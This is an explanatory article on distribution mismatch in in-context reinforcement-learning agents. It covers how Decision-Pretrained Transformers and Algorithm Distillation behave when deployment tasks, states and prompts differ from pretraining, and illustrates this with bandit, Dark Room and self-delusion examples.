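# Distribution mismatch in in-context reinforcement-learning agents

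## What is an in-context reinforcement-learning agent, and how can deployment differ from its pretraining?

An in-context reinforcement-learning agent is a pretrained neural network, usually a transformer, that learns a new task by reading a record of what has happened in that task so far, while its weights stay frozen. In conventional reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and collects rewards while a training algorithm keeps adjusting the network's weights, normally from scratch for every new task. In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead trains the weights in one pretraining phase that covers many tasks. Afterwards, the network takes in the current situation and the record (the prompt, or in-context dataset) and outputs an action. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the desired behaviour in-context improvement, meaning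 that the agent earns more reward as its prompt fills with information about the task.

The data an agent encounters in deployment may differ from the data its network was pretrained on. The agent may face unfamiliar tasks, situations for which it saw few training examples, or kinds of prompts that its pretraining never included. Gaps like these are called distribution mismatch. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) listed all three in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), and much of the later work on the problem starts from DPT.

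### Bandits, decision processes and regret

The simplest decision problem in the field is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version with $K$ actions, or arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed, unknown distribution. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given.

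Suppose a news site has three possible headlines for a story. Readers click on the first with probability 0.2, the second with 0.5 and the third with 0.8, and each click counts as a reward of 1. The site doesn't know these probabilities. If it shows only the first headline, it will never learn that the third is better, so it has to explore. If it rotates all three forever, it will keep showing readers worse headlines after it has enough data to drop them, so at some point it has to exploit what it has learned.

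Regret measures how well an algorithm handles this trade-off. It is the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always choosing the best arm:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round $t$, and $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm. Suppose the site shows the first headline to two readers, the second to three and the third to five. Always showing the third would bring 8 clicks on average. The actual choices bring an average of 0.4 + 1.5 + 4.0 = 5.9, so the regret is 2.1. The formula uses means, so a lucky click on a bad headline does not reduce the regret.

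A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states, such as positions in a maze. Lee and colleagues define one as $\tau = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, R, H, \rho \rangle$, where $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions. The transition function $T$ (no longer the number of rounds) gives the probability of each next state, and the reward function $R$ gives the reward; both depend only on the current state and action. An episode lasts $H$ steps and begins in a state drawn from $\rho$. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest expected total reward. As with bandits, regret is the expected reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of the agent's policy, summed over episodes. A bandit is an MDP with a single state and one-step episodes. A task is one bandit or MDP with its own rewards and dynamics, which the agent does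 not know at the start.

Showing a headline does not affect the choice the site faces with the next reader. In an MDP, by contrast, an action also influences the agent's next state, so the policy affects which states the agent encounters.

### Two ways to pretrain the agent

Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation (AD) in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks, saved its complete learning history on each, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in those histories. Because the algorithm improves over the course of each history, a transformer that sees several episodes at once can predict well only if it reproduces that improvement.

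DPT drops the imitation of a learning process and goes straight for the best action. Each training example takes four steps to build:

1. Sample a task $\tau$ from the pretraining task distribution $\mathcal{T}_{pre}$. In their basic bandit experiments Lee and colleagues drew five arms, each with a mean reward picked uniformly between 0 and 1, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every reward.
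2. Collect a prompt $D$ in that task from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_{pre}(\cdot\,;\tau)$. It holds $n$ transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The actions may come from a random policy, an expert or another learning algorithm.
3. Draw a query state $s_{query}$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_{query}$, independently of the prompt. This is the state for which the model must name an action. A bandit has only one.
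4. Label the query state with an action $a^*$ from the optimal policy for the task.

In the headline example, the prompt might record six showings of the first headline, three of the second, and one of the third, which got no click. The label is still the third headline, because whoever writes the label knows the true click rates. The model isn't given these rates, and it cannot find the answer by copying the most frequent or most successful action in the prompt. It can learn, over many tasks, how often each action is the right one after a record like this. When the record contains little data, the best prediction spreads its probability over several headlines.

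The four steps together define the joint pretraining distribution, with one factor for each:

$$P_{pre}(\tau, D, s_{query}, a^*) = \underbrace{\mathcal{T}_{pre}(\tau)}_{\text{task}} \times \underbrace{\mathcal{D}_{pre}(D;\tau)}_{\text{prompt}} \times \underbrace{\mathcal{D}_{query}(s_{query})}_{\text{query state}} \times \underbrace{\pi^*_\tau(a^* \mid s_{query})}_{\text{label}}$$

Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the expected prediction loss under this distribution:

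$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{pre}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s_{query}, D_j)$$

$M_\theta$ is the model, and $D_j$ is the prompt cut off after its first $j$ transitions. The loss is large when the model gives the correct action a low probability. Summing over $j$ trains the model on short prompts as well as long ones, which it needs to start a task with almost no information.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) describes both methods in terms of two algorithms. A context algorithm chooses the actions that appear in the prompt, and an expert algorithm supplies the actions that the model learns to predict. AD uses the same algorithm for both. In DPT, the expert algorithm uses knowledge of the task, while the context algorithm can be as simple as choosing actions at random. DPT's prompts are therefore easy to collect, but its labels require the optimal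 action or a good substitute, such as the action of an agent already trained on that one task.

### Deployment, offline and online

After pretraining, the designers freeze the weights and give the model a new task from a test distribution $\mathcal{T}_{test}$. In offline deployment, the agent receives an existing prompt that never changes. At every state it visits, it takes the action with the highest probability under the model.

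Online deployment begins with an empty prompt. The agent samples actions from the model's predicted distribution instead of always taking the most likely one, and the resulting interactions become the prompt for later decisions. Sampling lets the agent explore, because it tries different actions when the model is uncertain. Under ideal conditions, this procedure amounts to posterior sampling, a Bayesian method that draws one plausible task and acts optimally for it. In their MDP experiments, Lee and colleagues add interactions to the prompt one whole episode at a time. In bandits, an episode is a single pull, so the prompt grows after every round, as Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. Before the first pull, the model's output is in effect its prior belief about which arm is best.

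*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a larger model, with 928 million parameters, trained on 209 control tasks from ten domains, including robotic manipulation, building climate control and driving. Each training example still combines a query state, a prompt and a target action, and the model can still be deployed in both modes. The target actions come from demonstrator policies, which need not be exactly optimal. During online deployment, the agent adds each transition to the prompt immediately and drops the oldest when the prompt is full.

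### Where the two distributions part

Each of the first three factors in the pretraining distribution has a counterpart in deployment, and nothing forces the two to agree.

At deployment, the task factor changes from $\mathcal{T}_{pre}$ to $\mathcal{T}_{test}$, and the new tasks may have different rewards, different dynamics or both. The label factor adds no mismatch of its own, because each task determines its optimal policy and the agent receives no labels at deployment.

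At deployment, the states the agent visits replace the query states its designers chose for pretraining. Imitation learning, in which a model learns from an expert's demonstrations, has long had the same difficulty. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the states a policy meets depend on its earlier actions, so it can make few errors on the expert's states and still make many on the states it reaches by itself. DPT's designers have an advantage because they can choose $\mathcal{D}_{query}$ freely, without restricting it to states on an expert's path.

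Finally, the prompts can differ between pretraining and deployment. Offline, this happens if a different policy collected the data. Online, the agent fills the prompt itself, which is harder to plan for. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, isolate the online case in a class of problems without state transitions, which includes bandits and pricing. They keep the task distribution the same in training and testing, so only the source of the actions in the history $H_t$ changes. In training, $a_t = f(H_t)$, where the designers fixed the function $f$ beforehand. In testing, $a_t = \mathrm{TF}_{\hat\theta}(H_t)$, where $\mathrm{TF}_{\hat\theta}$ is the trained transformer. They call this mismatch "somewhat inevitable", because nobody can know the final weights while still generating the data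 that will produce them. If the training prompts are random, more successful training makes the mismatch larger, because the model is trained to choose optimal actions and so behaves less like the prompts it trained on.

Lee and colleagues described the three differences with varying certainty. In their account, the agent "invariably" visits states in different proportions from $\mathcal{D}_{query}$, test tasks "likely" differ from pretraining tasks, and prompts "can" differ, especially online. They expected that a model with sufficiently diverse pretraining would "ideally" be robust to these differences "to some extent". This is a reasonable hope, since varied pretraining leaves fewer situations that are wholly new, but they stated it only as a hope, without yet specifying how much diversity is sufficient or how robust the model would be.

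### The three mismatches in Dark Room

Dark Room is a small navigation problem in which the differences are easy to count. Laskin and colleagues used a 9 by 9 grid and 20-step episodes that began in the centre. In the version of Lee and colleagues, the agent has 100 steps on a 10 by 10 grid, and at each step it moves left, right, up or down, or stays where it is. It earns 1 for every step it spends on the goal square and 0 for every other step. It observes its own coordinates but not the goal's location, so it can only learn from the reward that it has reached the goal. Each of the 100 squares defines one task, in which that square is the goal.

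For pretraining, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts per goal by running a uniformly random policy for 100 steps. They drew the query states uniformly from the grid. The labels follow a rule that moves the agent vertically until it is level with the goal, then horizontally until it gets there. They trained on 80 of the goals and tested on the other 20, starting every test episode in the corner at (0, 0).

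The test tasks differ from the pretraining tasks because the 20 held-out goals have zero probability in pretraining, and the test uses only those goals. This mismatch is mild, since the room, the actions and the form of the reward all stay the same. Scrambling what the five actions do would also change the task, and more severely.

Query states can be distributed very differently in deployment than in pretraining. Suppose the goal is at (6, 4) and the agent already knows the way. It makes four vertical moves and six horizontal ones, then stays put. Of the 100 states in which it must act during the episode, 90 are the goal square, which accounted for about 1 in 100 queries during pretraining. Another ten squares come up once each, and the remaining 89 never do. Every square still appeared among the training queries, so the agent never encounters an entirely new one. If the designers had drawn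 query states only from direct routes between the corner and the training goals, an agent that strayed could have reached a square with few or no labels.

The prompts in deployment also differ sharply from those in pretraining. A random walk in this room collects a total reward of 1.1 on average, so a typical pretraining prompt contains about one rewarded step or none. Once the agent has found the goal at (6, 4) and can return to it directly, one of its own episodes contains about 90 rewarded steps. A failed search also differs from a random walk, because it covers the squares that the model's predictions favoured, perhaps the same few repeatedly.

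### Why online use can combine all three

When the agent starts in the corner with an empty prompt and one of the held-out goals, the task mismatch is present from the first step. Throughout the first episode, the agent acts with no record of the task, because Lee and colleagues update the prompt only when an episode ends. Its sampled actions take it through some squares and not others, and the squares it visits are the query states of that episode. These states then go into the prompt for the second episode, where they influence the model's action probabilities and therefore which squares the agent visits next.

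The agent's own actions cause both the mismatch in states and the mismatch in prompts, and each can worsen the other. Pretraining had no such link, because in the product of four factors the query state is independent of both the task and the prompt. Online, the same policy produces both the states and the prompt. If the first search misses the goal and the model infers the wrong thing from the record, the agent may search the same squares again and make its next prompt even more lopsided.

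Other uses of the agent avoid some of these problems. Offline deployment on a held-out goal, with data the agent did not collect, can also involve all three mismatches, but the prompt is fixed, so the agent's mistakes cannot make it worse. A bandit has only one state, so the states cannot differ, but if the agent is online, its prompt still comes from its own interactions. If the test tasks come from the pretraining distribution, an online agent in an MDP faces only the two mismatches its own actions create.

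## What would a perfectly trained agent do under each mismatch?

Suppose DPT were perfectly trained, so that for every prompt and query state it outputs exactly the action probabilities that the pretraining distribution implies. No real model achieves this, but the ideal is useful because a mismatch that harms even this agent needs a different remedy from one that harms only imperfectly trained agents.

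### The ideal model samples from a posterior

Posterior sampling starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each task the agent might face. The algorithm draws a task from the prior and acts on that draw. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with the rewards and state changes it observed, and draws the next task from the updated distribution, the posterior. For bandits, researchers call this Thompson sampling.

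The ideal DPT behaves in the same way, as Lee and colleagues proved, although it never explicitly draws a task. Their central assumption is the first equality below, which must hold for every action, query state and prompt:

$$M_\theta(a \mid s_{query}, D) = P_{pre}(a \mid s_{query}, D) = \int \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s_{query})\, P_{pre}(\tau \mid D)\, d\tau$$

The second equality follows from how the training data is built. Each task contributes its own optimal action, weighted by the task's probability given the prompt, so drawing an action from this mixture is equivalent to drawing a task from the posterior and taking that task's optimal action. Training pushes the model toward this mixture because the expected log loss is lowest when each action's probability equals the posterior probability that the action is optimal, as Wang and colleagues show.

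In the news site example, suppose again that there are three headlines, and that in every pretraining task their click rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with all six orders equally likely. The prompt records two readers, one who saw the first headline and did not click, and one who saw the second and clicked.

| Click rates of headlines 1, 2 and 3 | Probability of this record | Posterior | Best headline |
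|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.06 | 1 |

Adding up the rows gives an 8% chance that the first headline is best, 62% for the second and 30% for the third. The ideal model outputs these three numbers. Online, it would show the third headline to the next reader with probability 0.3, although nobody has seen it yet.

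### Keeping to one plan for a whole episode

Drawing each action separately works poorly in tasks with several steps. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is equally likely to be ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right. DPT as described so far gives each direction a probability of one half at every step, which amounts to drawing a new task each time. The agent wanders back and forth around the middle, and its chance of walking straight to either end in ten steps is 2 in 1,024. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) uses a similar example to argue that the sampler should draw once per episode and follow the resulting policy throughout.

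Lee and colleagues therefore proved their theorem for a modified DPT, which also reads a list $\xi$ of states paired with actions. In training, the designers draw these states independently of the task and label them with the task's optimal actions, which requires no further interaction with it. In deployment, the list holds the states the agent has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there. After $h$ steps, the posterior over tasks becomes

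$$P_{pre}(\tau \mid D, \xi_h) \propto P_{pre}(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i=1}^{h} \pi^*_\tau(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The model thus treats the agent's earlier actions as optimal and rules out any task in which they would have been wrong. After one step to the right in the corridor, only the right-hand goal remains, so the agent walks to that end, even though its step gave no evidence about where the goal is. The list of actions only keeps the agent committed to its first draw until the next episode, when it draws again.

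With this change, the ideal model and a posterior sampler with prior $\mathcal{T}_{pre}$ produce every sequence of states and actions with the same probability, given the same prompt. The proof is by induction. At the first step, both average the optimal policies over the same posterior. If they have matched up to some later step, the task's dynamics give them the same distribution over the next state, and their earlier actions change the posterior in the same way. The result holds for any task, as long as the prompt has non-zero probability under pretraining.

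In bandits the list is always empty, so the theorem covers ordinary DPT. In MDPs it does not quite cover the agent that Lee and colleagues tested, because they used the original version without the list, which they call "a convenient approximation".

### Why the source of the prompt drops out

A prompt contains actions as well as rewards, so its probability under a task depends partly on how the context algorithm chose those actions:

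$$\mathcal{D}_{pre}(D; \tau) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} R_\tau(r_i \mid s_i, a_i)\; T_\tau(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\; \mathcal{D}_{pre}(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1}; \tau)$$

Lee and colleagues call the prompts compliant if the last factor does not depend on $\tau$, which means each action may depend on the current state and the earlier part of the prompt, but not on hidden knowledge of the task. The factor then cancels when the posterior probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The table above has no column for how the site picked the headlines it showed, and one is unnecessary if the choice was compliant.

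Two compliant context algorithms therefore yield the same ideal model if they can produce the same prompts. For example, perfect training would produce the same model whether the designers filled the prompts with random actions or with actions chosen by Thompson sampling.

Suppose instead that an editor who knows the click rates chose the headlines, picking the best one with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The choices now give information about which headline is best, because the editor shows the first headline and then the second with probability 0.08 if either is the best, but 0.01 if the third is. Given the same record, a model pretrained on this editor's prompts would give the three headlines probabilities of 11%, 84% and 5%. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason why pretraining on expert-biased prompts changed their model's behaviour.

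Compliance is easier to break than that example suggests. Lee and colleagues count PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, among the compliant sources, which is correct if the prompt contains PPO's whole history in the task. But the actions in an episode from late in a PPO run reflect many earlier episodes that the prompt leaves out, so a direct walk towards one corner reveals the goal before any reward arrives. In one Dark Room experiment, Lee and colleagues sampled the prompts from stored PPO data, and these prompts do not satisfy the definition.

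Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion about prompts by way of the loss. For each history $H$, they define a Bayes-optimal decision function, whose output has the lowest expected loss given that history:

$$\mathrm{Alg}^*(H) = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(a, a^*) \mid H\right]$$

Here $a^*$ is the optimal action in the unknown task. The definition picks the best output for each history separately, so the same function minimises the expected loss however often each history occurs, and therefore whatever policy generated the histories, including the model's own. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, meaning that the frequencies of the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same.

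An optimal predictor can be a bad agent even without distribution mismatch. If actions are numbers, such as prices, and the loss is the squared error, $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ outputs the posterior average of the optimal actions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, average demand at price $a$ is either $2 - a$ or $0.8 - 0.2a$, with equal probability. The best price is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the model charges 1.5. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both cases, so the model can't learn from sales which case is true and charges 1.5 forever. Each round, it loses 0.25 in expected revenue compared with the best price in the first case and 0.05 in the second. DPT avoids this problem in bandits because it samples from a set of separate actions instead of averaging them.

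### States, prompts and tasks under the ideal model

The query distribution determines how often each state appears as a training query, but it does not affect the correct answer there. If every state the agent can reach had some chance of being a query, the ideal model is exact in all of them. In Dark Room, the goal square made up only 1% of the training queries, but an ideal agent that spends 90 of its 100 steps there performs no worse because of this mismatch. This depends on the designers drawing query states independently of the task. If they had drawn them from the route to each goal, a query in a far corner would itself have been evidence that the goal was nearby.

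Changed prompts are harmless for a similar reason. A deployed agent chooses its actions using only what it has observed about the task, so the prompts it collects are compliant. The ideal model interprets these prompts as accurately as the random ones from pretraining, provided that pretraining could have produced the same prompts.

Changed tasks do harm the ideal model, because its prior is the pretraining task distribution. Suppose the two orders in which the third headline is best had each made up 2% of pretraining tasks, and the other four orders 24% each. After the same two readers, the model would give the third headline a probability of 3% instead of 30%. If that headline is often best at deployment, the agent will be slow to try it. More data can correct a low prior probability, but not a prior probability of zero. Lee and colleagues bound the extra regret using the largest ratio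 of test to pretraining probability.

Taken literally, the posterior-sampling account predicts failure on the held-out goals in Dark Room. The ideal agent would search only for the 80 training goals and would come across any other goal by accident. The reward there would give the prompt zero probability under the pretraining distribution, so the ideal agent's next action would be undefined. But Lee and colleagues found that DPT did about as well on held-out goals as on training goals. The network must have learned something more general about coordinates and rewards that the account does not describe.

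When changed states or compliant prompts do cause a failure, the cause must be a departure from the ideal, such as too little training data, too small a network, or states and prompts that pretraining could not produce. Non-compliant prompts are a further cause. Of these, the shortage of data is the hardest to escape. Lee and colleagues cite a standard bound for a finite family $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate models that includes the exact one. After $N$ training examples, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

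$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{pre}} \left\| M_\theta - P_{pre} \right\|_1^2 \le \frac{8 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}$$

The left-hand side is an average over pretraining inputs. It can be 0.001 even if the error is 1 on one prompt in a thousand, where half the probability is on the wrong actions. An agent can therefore have a low average error and still err often if its own behaviour keeps producing such prompts. The distribution ratio is one way to measure this risk.

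A prompt can also be within the support of the training distribution in theory but never appear in practice. Once the agent in Dark Room has found the goal, its prompt may show it staying there for 90 steps. A uniformly random policy stays put for 90 steps in a row with a probability of about 1 in $10^{63}$, so no training set will ever contain such a prompt.

### Testing trained models against the ideal

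In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether trained models behave like posterior samplers. They allowed any prior and any fixed rule for turning a sampled task into an action, so a negative result would rule out more than the one sampler in Lee and colleagues' theorem. They trained small transformers on Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits. The Gaussian bandits had five arms and the same rewards as in Lee and colleagues' basic experiments. The Bernoulli bandits had five arms that gave rewards of 0 or 1. The linear bandits had ten arms, each with two known features, and each arm's mean reward was a weighted sum of its features with unknown weights.

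Chen and colleagues based one of their tests on sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that contain everything relevant to the posterior. In Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm are enough. They edited prompts without changing either one, by sorting the action-reward pairs from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise that cancels out. They used the second edit only for Gaussian bandits, because Bernoulli rewards must be 0 or 1. Neither edit would change a posterior sampler's action probabilities. For each setting, they compared the model's probabilities before and after the edit on 5,000 prompts, each from a different task. They then used a Hotelling test, which extends the paired t-test to several quantities at once, to check whether the average change was zero for every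 arm.

DPT failed all 56 of these tests. The largest p-value was 0.0002, for linear bandits with self-collected prompts of 25 steps and replaced rewards, and many were below $10^{-300}$. With 5,000 prompts, even a slight shift produces a tiny p-value, but working back to the test statistic gives a rough estimate of the shift's size. In the weakest case, the average shift was about 0.08 standard deviations of the variation between prompts. It was 0.3 to 0.4 for sorted offline prompts in Gaussian bandits, and more than 0.5 in the Gaussian tests with p-values below $10^{-300}$. The average shifts therefore range from very small to moderate, although larger changes on individual prompts can cancel out in an average.

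The edited prompts are very unusual. Fifty rewards in random order have a 1 in 50 factorial chance of being sorted. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of almost 0.6, twice that of the Gaussian rewards in pretraining. The tests therefore don't establish how close DPT is to the posterior on ordinary prompts. They do show that its choices depend on features of the prompt that an ideal agent would ignore. The ideal agent is protected from changed prompts because it ignores such features.

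Sensitivity to order explains only part of the result. Lee and colleagues' DPT gets no information about each transition's position in the prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues' version learns a code for each position. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt the network so that order could not affect its output. This removed the effect of sorting, but DPT still failed every test with replaced rewards.

### Predictions that should not drift

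The other test concerns how the model's probabilities change as data arrive. After the first reader ignored the first headline, the ideal model gives the second headline a 43.3% chance of being best. If the site shows the second headline next, the model's predicted probability of a click is 0.56. A click would raise the headline's chance of being best to 61.9%, and no click would lower it to 19.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is again 43.3%. When future data come from its own predictions, a posterior sampler's action probabilities are martingales, which means that their expected future values always equal their present values.

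Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had used the same idea to test language models including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found systematic violations. DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so the test can't be run on it directly. Chen and colleagues trained two variants instead. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in histories generated by Thompson sampling. From each fixed starting prompt, they had the model generate 5,000 continuations and checked whether its average action probabilities changed.

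DPT′ failed every test, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because even an exact DPT′ would drift. It learns to predict the reward of the best arm, so its continuations are too optimistic about whichever arm it picks. In the headline example, after the first reader's refusal, one imagined round would on average move the first headline's probability from 13.3% to 12.3%. Testing GDPT is fairer because it learns to continue whole histories, and it failed 78 of 80 tests. The two exceptions were both in Bernoulli bandits with self-collected starting prompts, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Both variants also failed all the tests with edited prompts.

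### Similar regret from different probabilities

GDPT's regret in Gaussian bandits nevertheless stayed close to that of Thompson sampling, even though the two gave different action probabilities for the same prompts. This is possible because regret weights each probability by what the action costs. If the model chooses arm $j$ with probability $p_j$, and that arm's mean reward is $\Delta_j$ below the best, the expected regret in that round is

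$$\sum_j p_j \Delta_j$$

Suppose three arms have mean rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20. Moving 0.1 of the action probability from the best arm to the second-best lowers expected reward by 0.002 per round, or 1 over 500 rounds. Moving the same amount to the worst arm lowers it by 30 over 500 rounds. A statistical test of the action probabilities can easily detect either error, but only the second error would stand out in a plot of regret.

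Some departures from the posterior help, because Thompson sampling is not optimal for every problem and can explore more than a simple one requires. In a 20-arm bandit with only four possible tasks, Wang and colleagues found that their trained transformer had lower regret than exact posterior sampling, mainly because it chose better actions in the early rounds.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the posterior can make regret grow linearly with time, because the agent explores too little to collect the data that would correct the error. Under some conditions, forcing the agent to explore restores sublinear regret even when the error is large. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) gives a related worst case, in which the error shrinks with the number of samples $n$ as $n^{-1/2}$ but regret still grows at least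 as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

Suppose the best arm returned low rewards in its first few pulls, and the exact posterior now assigns it a 2% probability of being the best. A posterior sampler will pull it again after about 50 rounds on average, and the new rewards can then correct the estimate. A model that assigns the arm 0% is off by only two percentage points, but it will never pull that arm again, so its prompt will never contain the rewards that could change its output.

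## What happens when the agent's own actions write its prompt?

An agent that works online learns from data that its own mistakes have shaped. In a bandit, each round has three steps:

$$a_t \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid D_{t-1}), \qquad r_t \sim R_\tau(\cdot \mid a_t), \qquad D_t = D_{t-1} \cup \{(a_t, r_t)\}$$

The agent samples an action, receives its reward and adds both to the prompt. A bad prediction in round 3 can therefore change every later prompt, and so every later prediction.

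An agent that stops choosing an arm too early never collects the rewards that would correct its mistake. Feeding the agent's actions back into its prompt can also cause errors even when the agent keeps receiving informative rewards. The actions may produce prompts so unlike the training prompts that the model interprets them incorrectly, or the model may wrongly treat the actions themselves as evidence about the task.

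### Training on experts alone

Laskin and colleagues compared AD with a variant they called expert distillation, which uses the same model and training objective. Its training histories come only from experts that have already mastered their tasks, so they contain no trial and error.

One experiment compared AD with expert distillation on a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. AD's training histories came from UCB, an algorithm that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. AD learned reliably, while expert distillation did better than random guessing but could not learn reliably. Task mismatch cannot explain that failure, because the test tasks came from the training distribution. AD also improved in all the navigation problems, which included Dark Room and Watermaze, a 3D maze that the agent sees as images. Expert distillation failed to explore in most of them.

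Dark Room suggests why. In the 9 by 9 version, an ideal expert that starts in the centre reaches any goal within eight steps and can stay there for the rest of its 20-step episode, so its history soon contains a reward. A new agent that searches the wrong part of the room ends its first episode with 20 unrewarded steps in its prompt. Training on ideal experts includes no such prompt, so it doesn't teach the agent where to look next.

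Laskin and colleagues explain the failure slightly differently. They argue that expert data shows no learning progress and so gives the model no improvement to imitate. In another experiment, they filled the prompt with data from policies at various points in the source algorithm's training, from nearly random to nearly expert. AD improved on each policy until it was close to optimal. Expert distillation improved slightly at first, then stayed at about the level of the policy in its prompt. This result fits both explanations, because poor behaviour was unfamiliar to the expert-distillation model, which had also never been trained on examples of such behaviour improving.

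### One policy, two sources of data

A cleaner test keeps the trained agent fixed and changes only who collected its data. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a different kind of agent in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*. An encoder network compresses the history of the current task into a vector $z$, the task representation, and a policy network chooses actions from $z$ and the current state. The weights stay fixed while the agent adapts, so the history works like a prompt.

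Pong and colleagues trained the agent on stored data from many tasks and then let it adapt to either stored data or data it had collected itself. In the Ant Direction problem, a simulated four-legged robot has to infer from rewards which way to run. To measure how the representations changed, they computed the distance between the encoder's output distribution and a fixed reference distribution, which was much larger when the agent had collected the data. The agent's return improved over training when it adapted to stored data and dropped when it adapted to its own. With stored data, it ran in many directions, as the various tasks required, but with its own data it only ran up and to the left.

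A follow-up experiment suggests that the agent's own data probably contained enough information about the task, but the policy had been unable to use it. Pong and colleagues let the agent collect more data without true rewards and labelled it with a reward model trained on the stored data. In this phase they updated the policy and its value estimates but not the encoder. The robot's exploratory movements looked much the same as before, but it now ran in many directions whichever data it adapted to.

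The difference between two sources of data can seem trivial to a human. Pong and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose stored data came from a person steering it smoothly, while the learned policy makes it jitter. The jitter doesn't necessarily stop the arm from exploring, but it changes the history given to the encoder.

The remedy raised returns on held-out tasks in all six simulated domains where they tried it, often to about the level of an agent trained online with true rewards. These gains are weaker evidence about mismatch than the Ant Direction test, because the extra phase also gave the agent more training data. For most of the domains, the stored data held only six short runs per task, taken from training that they had stopped early.

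### Mistaking an action for evidence

A model can treat an action it chose itself as evidence about the task, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. For example, a fast-food chatbot might make up an answer and tell a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. That sentence is then part of the conversation, and in the model's training data such sentences usually came from people who knew the menu. The model therefore predicts the rest of the conversation as if cheeseburgers were available.

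Their minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns to predict the expert's choices and their results. When the model has to choose for itself, it gives each box a probability of one half, which is correct. But if it then opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because in training the expert opened box 1 only when it held the prize. The model would be just as certain of a prize if it had opened box 2.

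The mistake is to condition on the action when the agent has in fact intervened. With $\tau$ for the task, $a$ for the action and $r$ for the reward, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\tau \mid a, r) \propto P(\tau)\, P(a \mid \tau)\, P(r \mid \tau, a), \qquad P(\tau \mid do(a), r) \propto P(\tau)\, P(r \mid \tau, a)$$

The formula on the left applies when the expert chose the action based on the task, and the one on the right applies when the agent chose it without knowing the task. The notation $do(a)$ marks an action imposed from outside, so the factor $P(a \mid \tau)$ disappears. The agent may learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action. In the box example, the prediction returns to one half after the agent opens box 1.

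Real demonstrators make mistakes and real rewards are noisy, but the effect persists. Suppose there are two arms and two equally likely tasks. In each task, the better arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other arm with probability 0.4. In the training prompts, an informed demonstrator picked the better arm 90% of the time. A model that has learned these prompts perfectly will count each pull of arm 1 as evidence that arm 1 is better, with a strength of

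$$\ln \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms have base $e$. The reward contributes far less. A payment shifts the log odds by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ one way and a failure by the same amount the other way. On average, this favours the true task by

$$0.6 \times 0.41 - 0.4 \times 0.41 \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

One action therefore weighs as much as about 27 average rewards. Suppose arm 2 is better, but the agent happens to start with arm 1 and no pull ever pays:

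| Unrewarded pulls of arm 1 | Correct probability that arm 1 is better | Probability if the model counts its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 86% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% |
| 3 | 23% | 99.5% |
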